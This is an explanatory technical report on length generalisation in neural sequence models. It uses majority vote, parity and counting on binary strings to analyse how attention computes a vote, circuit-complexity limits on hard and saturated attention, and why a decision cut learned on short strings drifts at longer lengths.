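# Length Generalisation in Neural Sequence Models: Majority Vote and Counting Tasks

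## The tasks, the models and what length generalisation means

Length generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning model to stay accurate on inputs longer than any in its training data. It is a concern for sequence models, which take an ordered list of symbols, such as the words of a document or the digits of a number, and return either an answer about the list or a guess at what comes next. Nearly all current sequence models are neural networks, which are large formulas with adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure tunes the weights until the outputs match a set of examples.

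Researchers study length generalisation in full-scale language models and on tasks small enough to analyse completely. One of the simplest is majority vote: given a string of ones and zeros, decide whether the ones outnumber the zeros. A person who can do this for five symbols can do it for five hundred, but a neural network trained only on short strings may either stay accurate on long ones or do no better than guessing, depending on the task, the network's design and the details of training.

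### Four tasks on binary strings

Let n be the number of symbols in an input and p the fraction of them that are ones. In the majority task, the label is 1 if the string has more ones than zeros and 0 otherwise, so the correct cut is p = 1/2. Ties can occur at even lengths. Experimenters usually label them 0, a convention that the blog post *what transformers learn when they solve majority* examines closely. Zhu and Chiang (2026), in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, avoid ties by using only odd lengths.

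The parity label is 1 if the number of ones is odd. In counting, the output is the number of ones. The fourth task, "return the first symbol", depends on a single position, so it is a useful comparison for the other three.

The string 1 0 1 1 0 has n = 5 and three ones, so p = 3/5. Its majority label is 1, its parity label is 1, its count is 3 and its first symbol is 1. Small changes to the string pull these answers apart:

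| String | Majority | Parity | Count | First symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 1 1 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 0 1 1 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 0 1 0 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 1 1 1 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Flipping any one of the five symbols in the top row changes its parity, but its majority changes only when the flipped symbol is one of the three 1s. An input's sensitivity is the number of symbols whose individual flips change the label, so here it is five for parity and three for majority. The bottom row has the same symbols in a different order, which changes only the first-symbol answer.

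"Counting" has other meanings in this literature. In the counting task of *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023), the model receives two numbers, say 2 and 5, and must write out 2 3 4 5. With a larger alphabet, counting can also mean finding how often a given symbol occurs. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) examines how the difficulty of basic counting tasks grows with vocabulary size as well as length.

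### Recurrent networks and transformers

A recurrent network processes a string one symbol at a time. It keeps a state, which is a fixed-size list of numbers, and at each step it computes a new state from the old state and the next symbol. After the last symbol, a final formula turns the state into an answer. Parity suits this design because the state only has to record whether the number of ones so far is even or odd. *Rational Transductors* (2026) gives a construction that uses (1, 0) for even and (0, 1) for odd. A 0 leaves the state alone and a 1 swaps the two numbers. On 1 0 1 1 0 the state runs odd, odd, even, odd, odd, so the label is 1. The procedure doesn't depend on n, so it is correct for strings of any length. Majority needs a running tally of ones minus zeros, which on the same string runs 1, 0, 1, 2, 1. The tally can grow as large as n, so the network has to represent larger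 numbers as strings get longer. A person can write down both solutions, but training may not find them.

A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, has no running state of this kind. It handles the positions in parallel and moves information between them by attention. For a given position, the network computes a score for every position on which it may draw, turns the scores into weights, and takes the weighted average of the vectors (lists of numbers) that stand for the symbols. The usual way to turn scores into weights is the softmax. If the scores are s₁, …, sₙ, then position j gets the weight

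exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)).

The weights are positive and add up to 1. If all the scores are equal, every weight is 1/n and attention returns a plain average, which is called uniform attention. If each one in the string contributes the number 1 and each zero contributes 0, this average is exactly p. If one score is far above the rest, attention comes close to copying a single position, but the gap needed grows with the length of the string. A position with a score of 2, when all others score 0, gets 65 per cent of the weight in a string of 5 symbols but only 13 per cent in a string of 50.

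A transformer stacks several layers, each with an attention step followed by a small feed-forward network applied to each position separately. Most transformers also use layer normalisation, which keeps training stable by rescaling the vector at each position to a standard size. An average does not depend on order, so designers add position encodings, which give the position of each symbol. Some encodings are formulas, such as the pair (sin j, cos j) for position j in one of Zhu and Chiang's models and (j, j²) in another. Others are learned tables with one row per position, and if training stopped at position 50, the row for position 51 contains nothing useful. Position encodings are unnecessary for majority, parity and counting, where order is irrelevant, but necessary for the first-symbol task.

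### Testing beyond the training lengths

Let N be the longest length in training. An ordinary test measures accuracy on held-out examples that resemble the training examples, including in length. A test of length generalisation keeps the same rule but uses inputs whose length n exceeds N. Zhu and Chiang draw training lengths uniformly from 1 to 51 and test on strings of up to 511 symbols. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) trains on binary addition and other problems of length below 20 and tests on lengths from 20 to 60. Such a test is informative only if the model has mastered the training lengths. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) report that small transformers fail to fit even their training data on parity, so they have no learned rule to extend to longer inputs.

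Where a model does fit its training data, its score there is a poor guide to its accuracy beyond N. In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) further trained language models with between 244 million and 64 billion weights on parity, using strings of 10 to 21 bits. Accuracy was near perfect at those lengths and fell quickly at longer ones, with little difference between large and small models. They also trained networks of the same design on the same data, changing only settings such as the learning rate. Networks with roughly the same error at the training lengths differed widely in their error at longer ones.

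Two networks can differ in this way because short examples do not fully determine the rule. Zhou and colleagues point out that a transformer without position encodings defines, for any fixed weights, a function on sequences of every length. Training on short strings picks one of many such functions that agree on those strings. For example, the rules "the number of ones is odd" and "there is at least one 1" give the same labels (0, 0 and 1) to the empty string, 0 and 1, but different labels to 1 1. No amount of training on strings of length 0 and 1 can determine which rule is intended.

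Both rules are two-state automata, machines that are always in one of two states and can switch between them as they read each symbol. Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, proved that all strings up to length 2c − 2 are enough to identify any automaton with c states, so all strings up to length 2 are enough to resolve the ambiguity here.

Other rules can match majority on every short string. One such rule gives 1 when five times the number of ones exceeds six times the number of zeros. It agrees with majority on all 2,046 non-empty binary strings of up to 10 symbols. At length 11 the two rules differ on the 462 strings with six ones and five zeros, where majority gives 1 and the other rule gives 0 because 30 does not exceed 30. The other rule also uses every symbol and applies one formula at every length. It differs from majority only in requiring the fraction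 of ones to exceed 6/11 instead of 1/2, and no string of up to 10 symbols has a fraction of ones above 1/2 but not above 6/11.

The length of training strings needed therefore depends on which other rules the learner might consider. Chen and colleagues trace the theory to a 1967 result by E. Mark Gold, which guarantees that an idealised learner will find the right rule once its examples are long enough, but doesn't say how long that is. They give sufficient lengths for some programs in C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs describe what a transformer can compute by counting. For one-layer programs, which include majority, a length proportional to the square of the largest constant in the program is enough. For two-layer programs, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no algorithm can compute a sufficient length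 from the size of the program. These results assume that the learner gets every string up to the limit, correctly labelled, and searches all the candidate rules. Real training uses only a sample of the strings and adjusts the model's weights step by step.

### Why the label should depend on every symbol

Majority, parity and counting are good probes first of all because no small part of the string determines the answer. With random bits, someone who knows every symbol but one still has only an even chance of guessing the parity. For majority, a small part of the string helps slightly: a model that copies the first symbol is right about 56 per cent of the time at length 51 and about 52 per cent of the time at length 511. No such shortcut can get close to 100 per cent, so a model that does must be combining information from across the string.

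A few lines of code can also label any string correctly, with no annotators and no disputed cases apart from ties. There are more than two quadrillion binary strings of length 51, and Zhu and Chiang generate a fresh batch at every training step. When one of their models fails at length 511, the cause can't be a shortage of short examples or memorising.

Finally, the rule is the same at every length. Long legal contracts differ from short emails in subject, style and vocabulary, so a drop in a language model's accuracy on contracts has many possible causes. With binary strings, the experimenter can change n and little else, although the share of inputs labelled 1 may still shift with length unless the experimenter controls it.

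Binary strings are clean test data, but they hardly resemble language, because they have no meaning, ambiguity or grammar. *Which Word Orders Facilitate Length Generalization in LMs?* (2025) makes the same criticism of richer artificial languages, such as nested brackets, which researchers have long used for these tests. The outputs also differ. A majority model returns one bit, which is either right or wrong, whereas a language model predicts every token (a word or piece of a word) in turn, and its predictions can be better or worse by degrees. *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization* (2026) runs the equivalent test on real text, with models trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens and tested on sequences of up to 131,072. It measures perplexity, which is high where the model predicts badly, at each position in the sequence. Ideally, perplexity should not rise at positions beyond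 the training length, because extra context can only help in predicting the next token.

Most experiments on majority also start from a small network with random weights, whereas a large language model has already been trained on an enormous amount of text. Altabaa and colleagues found that pretrained models behave differently from small transformers on their tasks. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) shows that the more natural-language training a small language model had received, the better it handled longer versions of synthetic tasks after further training on them. A failure in a tiny network is therefore stronger evidence about the architecture and training method than about a commercial chatbot.

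### Long examples are rare

Length generalisation matters largely because long training examples are scarce and expensive. Otherwise, developers could train models at the lengths they need. In 2022, Anil and colleagues showed that lengths were heavy-tailed in two collections of reasoning problems, the machine-checked proofs in the Archive of Formal Proofs and the worked solutions in the MATH dataset of mathematics problems. Most items were short, and a few were very long. Long problems also vary more than short ones, so the few that exist cover their range poorly.

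Current training data have the same shape. In a census of public text collections, Freeburg (2026), in *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, found that the median web document has between 244 and 614 tokens, depending on the collection, against 77,297 for a collection of books. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, reports the lengths of the scientific PDFs in a pool of long documents that the model's developers filtered from their PDF collection and drew on for long-context training. About 12.7 million had 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, about a million had 64,000 to 128,000, and only 12,200 had more than a million. Training on long sequences also takes a lot of compute, so the developers did most of the training at 8,192 tokens and extended the model to 65,536 in a short, late stage. Most language models are trained in a similar way.

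Long text looks scarcer when measured by number of documents than by number of tokens. In the German web collection that *RefinedGAW* (2026) describes, the median web page has 337 tokens, yet documents of at least 131,072 tokens contain a quarter of all the tokens. Which measure matters depends on the task. For next-token prediction, every position in a long document is a training example. For a question about a whole document, such as whether the favourable reviews in a file outnumber the hostile ones, each document supplies only one example however long it is, so the number of documents matters.

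Developers also cannot fully make up the shortage of long documents by joining short ones together. In *Which Long Documents Matter?*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extended a language model to 128,000 tokens using either naturally long documents or the same amount of text in shorter documents packed into long sequences. The difference was small at test lengths of 8,000 tokens, but at 128,000 the model trained on naturally long documents scored about 3.3 points higher on RULER, a benchmark of long-input tasks. Choosing the long documents more carefully brought further gains, most consistently in retrieval, where the model must find a particular item in a long input. It did not consistently improve aggregation, the part of the benchmark closest to counting.

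## How attention computes a majority vote

A transformer with one layer and one attention head can decide a majority vote correctly at every length. Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith (2021) proved this in *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* by writing down weights that do it. Their network averages the whole string and checks whether the average is above or below one half. It needs no position encoding, and its weights don't depend on the string's length.

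### The weights, step by step

We can represent a one as the pair (1, 0) and a zero as (0, 1). An attention head multiplies each position's vector by a table of query weights to get its query vector, and by a table of key weights to get its key vector. The score from position i to position j is the dot product of i's query and j's key, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries.

Merrill and colleagues set all the query and key weights to zero, so every score is 0 and the attention is uniform. The head therefore outputs the average of the pairs, (p, 1 − p).

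Every transformer follows its attention heads with a linear map, which can add and subtract their outputs. Here the map subtracts the share of zeros from the share of ones and puts a 0 beside the result. This gives the pair (d, 0), where

d = (number of ones − number of zeros) / n.

Layer normalisation then subtracts the pair's mean from each number and divides the results by the standard deviation. The mean is d/2 and the standard deviation is |d|/2, so the result is (1, −1) when d is positive and (−1, 1) when d is negative. A linear classifier then outputs 1 if the first number exceeds the second and 0 otherwise.

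The closest possible votes at lengths 5 and 501 show the same weights at work on both:

| n | Ones | Zeros | Weight per symbol | Average | d | After normalisation | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 1/5 | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.2 | (1, −1) | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 1/5 | (0.4, 0.6) | −0.2 | (−1, 1) | 0 |
| 501 | 251 | 250 | 1/501 | (0.501, 0.499) | 0.002 | (1, −1) | 1 |
| 501 | 250 | 251 | 1/501 | (0.499, 0.501) | −0.002 | (−1, 1) | 0 |

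As sequences get longer, the number of ones needed for a majority rises from 3 to 251, but the fraction they must exceed stays at one half. The softmax divides by the number of positions, so no weight has to store n. If the head returned only the number of ones, the classifier would need a different threshold at every length.

Practical implementations add a small constant, typically 0.00001, to the variance inside layer normalisation to avoid dividing by zero. This changes the winning pair at length 501 from (1, −1) to about (0.30, −0.30), but the sign and the answer are still right. An exact tie gives (0, 0), which the classifier labels 0.

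The head with zero query and key weights also implements the basic operation of C-RASP. As Altabaa and colleagues describe the language, it can move information between positions only by counting how many positions so far have some yes-or-no property. Each count becomes a uniform-attention head that returns the fraction of positions with the property, which is enough to compare two counts. A C-RASP program for majority counts the ones, counts the zeros and compares them.

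### Softmax, hard and saturated attention

Theorists also study two kinds of attention that are easier to reason about than softmax attention. Hard attention gives all the weight to the position with the highest score, or to the leftmost such position if several tie. Saturated attention splits the weight equally among all the positions that tie for the highest score.

Suppose that a head gives every one in 1 0 1 1 0 a score of 2 and every zero a score of 0. The weights are then:

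| Attention | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.306 | 0.041 | 0.306 | 0.306 | 0.041 |
| Hard | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Saturated | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

Saturated attention is the limit of softmax attention as the scores grow. Multiplying all the scores in the example by ten leaves each zero with less than a billionth of the weight. Merrill and colleagues regard saturated attention as a fair model of practical networks, citing earlier findings that attention heads in the pretrained language models RoBERTa and T5 are approximately saturated.

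If all five scores are equal, softmax and saturated attention both give every position a weight of 1/5, so the majority construction is exact under both. Hard attention puts all the weight on the first symbol, so a network that used it would return the first symbol instead of the majority.

Uniform attention cannot efficiently replace softmax attention on every task. Altabaa and colleagues describe a family of look-up tasks where a network must find the value stored under a given key. One softmax head solves these tasks with vectors whose size grows in proportion to the task's size parameter m, while a network limited to uniform attention needs vectors whose size grows roughly as 2^m.

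### Why choosing single positions cannot produce a vote

Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022), in *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers*, proved that no transformer with hard attention and any fixed number of layers and heads can compute majority at every length, whatever its attention scores.

An informal argument makes this plausible. A hard-attention head copies one vector, so after K layers of H heads, a position holds copies of at most (H + 1)^K input symbols. For two layers of four heads that is 25, far fewer than 501. This is not a proof, because the choice of position also carries information. For example, if a head scores ones above zeros and still selects a zero, the string has no ones, so that one choice gives information about every symbol. A proof has to show that no sequence of such choices can compute a majority, and Hao and colleagues do this by comparing transformers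 with circuits.

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates that takes n bits and returns one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. AND and OR gates may have any number of inputs. The size of a circuit is the number of gates or, in some definitions, the number of wires. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Since a circuit has a fixed number of inputs, solving a task at every length takes a family of circuits, one for each n.

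AC0 is the class of tasks that such a family can solve with constant depth and a size that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. For example, one OR gate decides whether a string contains a one. To decide whether it contains two ones in a row, a circuit can use one AND gate for each adjacent pair and an OR gate to combine them, which takes n gates and a depth of two at any length.

A circuit can compute majority at length 5 with ten AND gates, one for every set of three positions, feeding an OR gate. At length 51, this method needs one AND gate for every set of 26 positions, which is about 248 trillion. Adding a fixed number of layers reduces the number of gates, but it still grows faster than any polynomial in the length. Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser proved in 1984 that neither majority nor parity is in AC0, the class of problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates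 can solve with constant depth and polynomial size.

Hao and colleagues show that a circuit in AC0 can simulate any hard-attention transformer. Each position starts with a record of only its symbol, its place in the string and the string's length n, which takes about 2 log₂ n bits plus a few for the symbol. Each head adds a copy of another position's record, so after a fixed number of layers the record still takes only a fixed multiple of log n bits. A record of c log₂ n bits has n^c possible values, so a circuit with one AND gate for each value can compute any function of the record, including attention scores, with depth three and polynomial size.

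The circuit then compares all pairs of scores at once, marks the leftmost position with the highest score, and copies that position's record. In total, one attention layer takes 11 levels of gates, regardless of the string's length. If a hard-attention transformer could compute majority, majority would be in AC0, which contradicts the 1984 theorem.

The proof places no limits on the functions that compute the scores or process each position, so a larger feed-forward network doesn't help. The proof fails for a head that averages, because the head can combine any of the 2^n subsets of the n positions, and the argument that a record has few possible values no longer holds.

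### Threshold gates

Majority is in the class TC0, which has the same limits on depth and size as AC0 but also allows threshold gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least k of its inputs are 1. For example, a gate with k = 3 outputs 1 on the input 110011. A single gate with k = 251 computes majority at length 501. TC0 contains every task in AC0, and it is strictly larger because it also contains majority.

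Merrill and colleagues proved that saturated transformers stay within TC0 if they use floating-point numbers. Moving from hard to saturated attention therefore resembles adding threshold gates to a circuit. Their proof allows a completely different circuit for each input length, whereas a transformer applies the same weights at every length. *Average-Hard Attention Transformers are Constant-Depth Uniform Threshold Circuits* (Strobl, 2023) shows that the result also holds for uniform circuits, where one procedure must generate the circuits for all lengths.

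These results give an upper bound on what a transformer can compute, and a transformer may still fail at a task within that bound. Parity is also in TC0, for example, but small transformers often fail to learn it.

### How many bits a count needs

The number of ones in a string of n symbols has n + 1 possible values, so log₂(n + 1) bits, rounded up, can store it. That is 3 bits for 5 symbols, 9 for 501 and 20 for a million. To compute the fraction of ones, a network also needs n, which takes about as many bits again. The total is O(log n), which means it grows no faster than a fixed multiple of log n.

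Merrill and colleagues extend this bound from a single count to every vector in every layer of a floating-point saturated transformer. The sum of n numbers is at most n times the largest, so each round of summing adds only about log₂ n bits. A whole layer holds O(n log n) bits across its n positions, but the feed-forward network at each position can access only O(log n) of them.

Without a limit on precision, attention can pass the whole string to the feed-forward network. In another of their constructions, a one at position j contributes 2^(j−1) to the average, so the average times n is the string written as a binary number, which can take n bits. If the feed-forward network may then apply any function to this number, attention needs to do no further computation. Merrill and colleagues show that with exact fractions in place of floating-point numbers, and weak limits on the other parts,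 saturated transformers can recognise any set of strings.

A constant number of bits would be too few. Suppose that a network reads the first 250 symbols of a 501-symbol string and must summarise them before it reads the rest. The first part may contain anything from 0 to 250 ones, and any two of these counts give different correct answers for some completion of the string. The summary therefore has to distinguish all 251 counts, which takes 8 bits, and longer strings need more. One of the theories that Altabaa and colleagues compare lets only a constant amount of information pass from earlier to later symbols, so it wrongly predicts that majority is hard for transformers. They also report a proof that softmax transformers can compute only functions in AC0 if every calculation is rounded to a constant number of bits.

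Real computers round to a constant number of bits, but the effect on majority depends on the number format. 32-bit floating-point numbers can distinguish the narrowest majority from a fraction of exactly 1/2 in sequences of up to about 16 million symbols. The 16-bit format bfloat16, common in training, has only eight significant bits, so it rounds 251/501 to exactly 1/2. The construction of Merrill and colleagues is less affected because it uses the difference d. Floating-point numbers are much more closely spaced near 0 than near 1/2, so bfloat16 can distinguish 1/501 from 0.

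### What trained transformers did

Merrill and colleagues also tested whether a transformer can learn majority from examples. They trained one-layer transformers with no position encoding, a learned table of encodings, or sinusoidal encodings. They drew the training lengths from a binomial distribution, that of the number of heads in 100 coin tosses, so the average length was 50 and nearly all strings had between 35 and 65 symbols. For the tests, they raised the number of tosses in steps from 100 to 500, which increased the average length from 50 to 250.

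The network without position encoding generalised best to longer strings, the learned table came second and the sinusoidal encoding was worst. This ranking fits the construction, which does not use position. Uniform attention mixes the average of the position vectors into the head's output, and this average can change with length even when the fraction of ones does not. For example, the slower waves in a sinusoidal encoding have a different average over 250 positions than over 50. Later comparisons have found that the best encoding varies by task.

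The predictions of hard-attention theories also failed when Altabaa and colleagues tested them on majority in 2026. They trained small softmax transformers on strings of 8 to 32 symbols, with five random starts for each combination of three model sizes and nine position schemes. At least one of the trained networks passed the test at every length up to 256. The pass mark was 90 per cent on a scale where the best constant answer scores 0, equivalent to a raw accuracy of about 95 per cent at length 256. The test strings were random, so a network could pass and still make mistakes when the vote was nearly tied.

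### A solution that exists and a solution that training finds

The theorem of Merrill and colleagues guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Altabaa and colleagues found that theories were much more reliable when they predicted that a task was hard than when they predicted that it was easy. Many predictions that a task is easy rest on hand-built weights like the ones above.

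Parity is the standard example. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) gives a one-layer solution in which attention adds up the ones and the feed-forward network works out whether the total is odd. The small transformers of Altabaa and colleagues nevertheless failed to learn parity. Liu and colleagues trained transformers to track parity with more than 99 per cent accuracy on new strings of the training length, 100 symbols, although they report the best of 20 runs and describe training as unstable. The difference may be that Liu and colleagues gave the network the correct state after every symbol, whereas Altabaa and colleagues labelled only the final answer.

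Liu and colleagues found heads in some of their trained networks that summed over the string with uniform attention, so training can find that part of the solution. But accuracy on parity fell sharply at lengths that did not occur in training. They attribute this to the feed-forward network that follows the sum. It learns from examples which totals are odd, and nothing in that training ensures it will be right about totals that never occurred.

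The last step is easier for majority because it is a single comparison with a cut that is the same at every length, but training still has to put the cut in the right place. Changing only the linear map, from p − (1 − p) to 5p − 6(1 − p), moves the cut to 6/11, which gives the rule from the previous section. The two networks give the same answer on every string of up to 10 symbols. Training also may not lead to uniform attention. In the experiments in *what transformers learn when they solve majority*, it led to a different kind of solution.

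## Why a vote learned on short sequences drifts on long ones

A cut of 6/11 gives the right majority on every string of up to 10 symbols but can fail at 11. A cut slightly closer to 1/2 first fails at a greater length, and short training strings can't rule it out either. This is the simplest reason a vote learned at one length loses accuracy at another, and elementary probability is enough to estimate the loss.

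### How tightly short strings fix the cut

The cut calculations in this section are original to this report. They replace the network with a rule that outputs 1 when the fraction of ones, p, exceeds a cut of 1/2 + e, where e is the error in the cut.

The rule is a fair stand-in for a one-layer transformer with ordinary softmax attention and no position encoding. If every one has a score of a and every zero a score of b, the ones together receive this share of the attention weight:

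p·exp(a) / (p·exp(a) + (1 − p)·exp(b)).

The length n has cancelled out, so the network must give the same output for 3 ones in 5 symbols as for 300 in 500. If its answer changes only once as p rises, the cut where it changes is the same at every length.

At an odd length n, the closest votes have fractions of 1/2 − 1/(2n) and 1/2 + 1/(2n). A correct cut must fall between them, so its offset e from 1/2 must satisfy |e| < 1/(2n). This limit is tightest at the longest training length, so training on all odd lengths up to N only requires |e| < 1/(2N). For N = 11, the cut may lie between 5/11 and 6/11, or about 0.455 and 0.545. For N = 51, it may lie between 25/51 and 26/51, or about 0.490 and 0.510.

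More short strings would not help, because no string of odd length up to 51 has a fraction of ones strictly between 25/51 and 26/51. Close votes are already common at these lengths, and one side wins by a single symbol in about 22 per cent of random strings of length 51. Two strings of length 511, one with 255 ones and one with 256, would force |e| below 1/1,022, a tighter limit than all the odd-length strings of up to 51 symbols can give together. The subtitle of *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026), "A Few Long Strings can Beat Many Short Ones", fits this case.

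### The error at longer lengths

Suppose that the test strings are fair random bits. Then p has a mean of 1/2 and a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). If e is positive, the rule is wrong when p lies above 1/2 but not above 1/2 + e. The width of that band is 2e√n standard deviations, so

error ≈ Φ(2e√n) − 1/2,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If e is negative, the same formula holds with |e|.

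The worst cut that training allows has |e| just under 1/(2N), which makes 2|e|√n equal to √n/N:

| Longest training length N | Test length n | √n/N | Accuracy with the worst allowed cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 301 | 1.58 | 56% |
| 51 | 511 | 0.44 | 83% |
| 51 | 2,601 | 1.00 | 66% |
| 51 | 10,001 | 1.96 | 52% |

In this model the cut stays fixed as n grows, but the fractions of random strings cluster more closely around 1/2, so more of them fall between 1/2 and the misplaced cut. Any fixed error in the cut, however small, eventually brings accuracy down to 50 per cent. With the worst allowed cut, about a third of the answers are wrong by the time n reaches N².

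Accuracy is typically higher than in the worst case. If the cut is equally likely to be anywhere in the allowed interval, the average accuracy is about 74 per cent for N = 11 at length 301 and 91 per cent for N = 51 at length 511. Training can also produce a much more accurate network than the data require. In *what transformers learn when they solve majority*, the networks trained with the Adam optimiser at length 11 scored 100 per cent at length 301, where the worst allowed cut would have scored 56 per cent.

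### Average accuracy and close votes

At length 511, a rule with the worst allowed cut for N = 51 is wrong on every string with 256 to 260 ones and right on every other string, including all those where the zeros win narrowly. Its accuracy is 83 per cent because 17 per cent of random strings fall in that range, rather than because it occasionally slips on strings of all kinds.

*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same concentration of difficulty in terms of sensitivity. At odd lengths, only strings with a majority of one have any sensitivity under the majority rule, and their sensitivity is (n + 1)/2, the number of symbols on the winning side. These strings make up 22 per cent of random strings at length 51 but only 7 per cent at length 511. A model that misjudged every string in which the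 1s win by one vote would lose 3.5 percentage points of accuracy at length 511 and less than a tenth of a point at length 1,000,001.

A high average score on long random strings is therefore much easier to reach than correctness on every string. To guarantee 95 per cent accuracy at length n, the cut model needs N to be about 8√n, which is 800 for strings of 10,001 symbols. Correctness on every string requires N = n, which leaves no length generalisation. These figures apply to fair random bits, and other distributions change the share of close votes.

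The success that Altabaa and colleagues reported on majority is good evidence that small transformers learn to aggregate over a whole string, but weaker evidence that they learn exactly where the cut belongs. In the cut model, a network can reach their pass mark of about 95 per cent at length 256 with an |e| as large as about 0.004, but a network with that |e| would score only about 72 per cent at length 10,000.

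A similar failure occurs in sorting. Gatmiry, Henry and Su (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained two-layer transformers to near-zero loss and found that they learned one of two kinds of solution, depending on the initial weights. The kind that did not use the second attention layer for sorting failed on longer inputs, partly because some types of input are rare at the training length but become more common beyond it. The shift is more extreme for majority, where fractions of ones strictly between 25/51 and 26/51 never occur at odd lengths up to 51 but occur in about a third of random strings of length 511.

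### Close outputs can still have different labels

Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) prove in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* that if the outputs of two idealised one-layer transformers differ by at most ε on every string up to some length N, they differ by at most a constant multiple of ε on strings of any length. The length N that suffices depends on the size of the weights, the number of distinct symbols and the numerical precision, and it grows in proportion to 1/ε² as ε shrinks.

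The proof resembles the cut argument. For any long string, it constructs a short one with nearly the same proportions of each symbol among the positions that receive attention. Each transformer gives nearly the same output on both strings, so two transformers that agree on short strings must nearly agree on long ones.

Networks with nearly equal outputs can still give different majority labels, though. Suppose one network outputs p − 1/2, another outputs p − 1/2 − ε, and each answers 1 when its output is positive. The outputs differ by ε at every length, which satisfies the theorem, but the labels differ whenever p falls between 1/2 and 1/2 + ε. To guarantee matching labels on the closest votes at length n, ε would have to be smaller than about 1/(2n). The sufficient N would then grow as n², which is longer than the strings in question. The theorem is therefore useful for tasks that tolerate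 small output errors, but not for exact majority.

### Exact-solution volume

Zhu and Chiang extend the same kind of question from the cut model's one adjustable number to all of a transformer's parameters. They ask what share of the possible parameter settings solves the task at length n, and how quickly that share falls as n grows.

Each parameter lies between −B and B, where B is a fixed number, so the allowed settings of a network with D parameters form a D-dimensional cube. The exact-solution volume at length n is the fraction of this cube where the network answers all 2^n input strings of length n correctly. It is also the probability of getting an exact solution by drawing each parameter uniformly and independently from its range.

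The network has one layer and one attention head. It multiplies every attention score by log n, the natural logarithm of the sequence length, before the softmax. A feed-forward network with one layer of h hidden units then turns the attention output into two numbers, one for each label, and the label with the larger number is the answer. The network has no layer normalisation and no residual connections, which would add a layer's input to its output. The version for majority has no position encoding and 5h + 20 parameters, or 60 with the 8 hidden units that Zhu and Chiang used in their experiments.

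They prove bounds for majority, parity, the first-symbol task and index lookup, where the last token gives a position and the network must return the symbol there. Θ(f(n)) means that, for large n, the volume stays between two constant multiples of f(n).

| Task | Position encoding | Exact-solution volume | Mean accuracy at length 511 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First symbol | (j, j²) | Θ(1) | 100% |
| Majority | none | Θ(1/(n log n)) | 82.6% |
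| Index lookup | (j, j²) | Θ(1/n³) | 59.6% |
| Parity | none | 0 when n > h + 1 | not trained |

For the first symbol, the attention scores only have to drop after position 1. Small changes to the parameters preserve this drop, and the log n factor concentrates attention more strongly on position 1 as the string grows. The same range of parameter settings therefore works at every sufficiently large length.

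Index lookup is harder because the score must peak at whichever position the last token specifies. Zhu and Chiang expand the difference between neighbouring scores and find two combinations of parameters whose errors grow with the position k, one in proportion to k² and the other to k. To keep the peak in place for every k up to n, the first combination must be within about 1/n² of zero and the second within about 1/n, and the product of these widths is about 1/n³.

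With 8 hidden units, no setting of the parameters solves parity at any length of 10 or more. The correct answer flips each time the number of ones rises by one, but each hidden unit can add only one bend to the function that separates the labels.

### The shrinking interval for majority

For majority, the order of the symbols doesn't matter, so the 2^n strings reduce to n + 1 possible counts of ones. The correct answer changes only once, between (n − 1)/2 and (n + 1)/2 ones. If attention is uniform, the share of attention on the ones is p, and these two counts give shares that are 1/n apart. The classifier must switch its answer within this gap, so the final bias, a constant that the network adds to one of its two outputs, has to fall in an interval whose width shrinks in proportion to 1/n, as in the cut model.

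The network multiplies its attention scores by log n, where n is the length of the string. Let δ be the score of a 1 minus the score of a 0. Each 1 then gets exp(δ log n) = n^δ times the attention weight of each 0, so the ratio of total weight on 1s to total weight on 0s is the ratio of their counts multiplied by n^δ. At length 511, this factor is about 23 for δ = 0.5 and 511 for δ = 1.

Strongly lopsided odds bring the attention shares of the two central counts closer together. At length 511, the gap between them is about 6 times narrower with δ = 0.5 than with δ = 0, and 128 times narrower with δ = 1. The gap stays close to its full width only when δ is within about 1/log n of zero, and such settings make up a fraction of the cube proportional to 1/log n. Multiplying this fraction by the 1/n for the bias gives the bound. The logarithm grows only from 3.9 at length 51 to 6.2 at length 511,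 so most of the decline comes from the narrowing interval for the bias.

The same factor n^δ can also make the cut itself move with length. Suppose δ = 0.1 and the classifier's threshold puts the cut at exactly 1/2 at length 51. The odds of ones to zeros at the cut are then (51/n)^0.1. This network is right on every string of every odd length up to 51, because at shorter lengths the cut moves too little to pass the closest votes. At length 511, the cut falls to 0.443, so the network wrongly answers 1 for every string with 227 to 255 ones, and its accuracy is about 50.5 per cent. With log n scaling, then, perfect accuracy up to N = 51 doesn't guarantee even the 83 per cent that it would with a fixed cut. The scaling helps on tasks that require singling out one position, but on majority vote it adds a way to fail.

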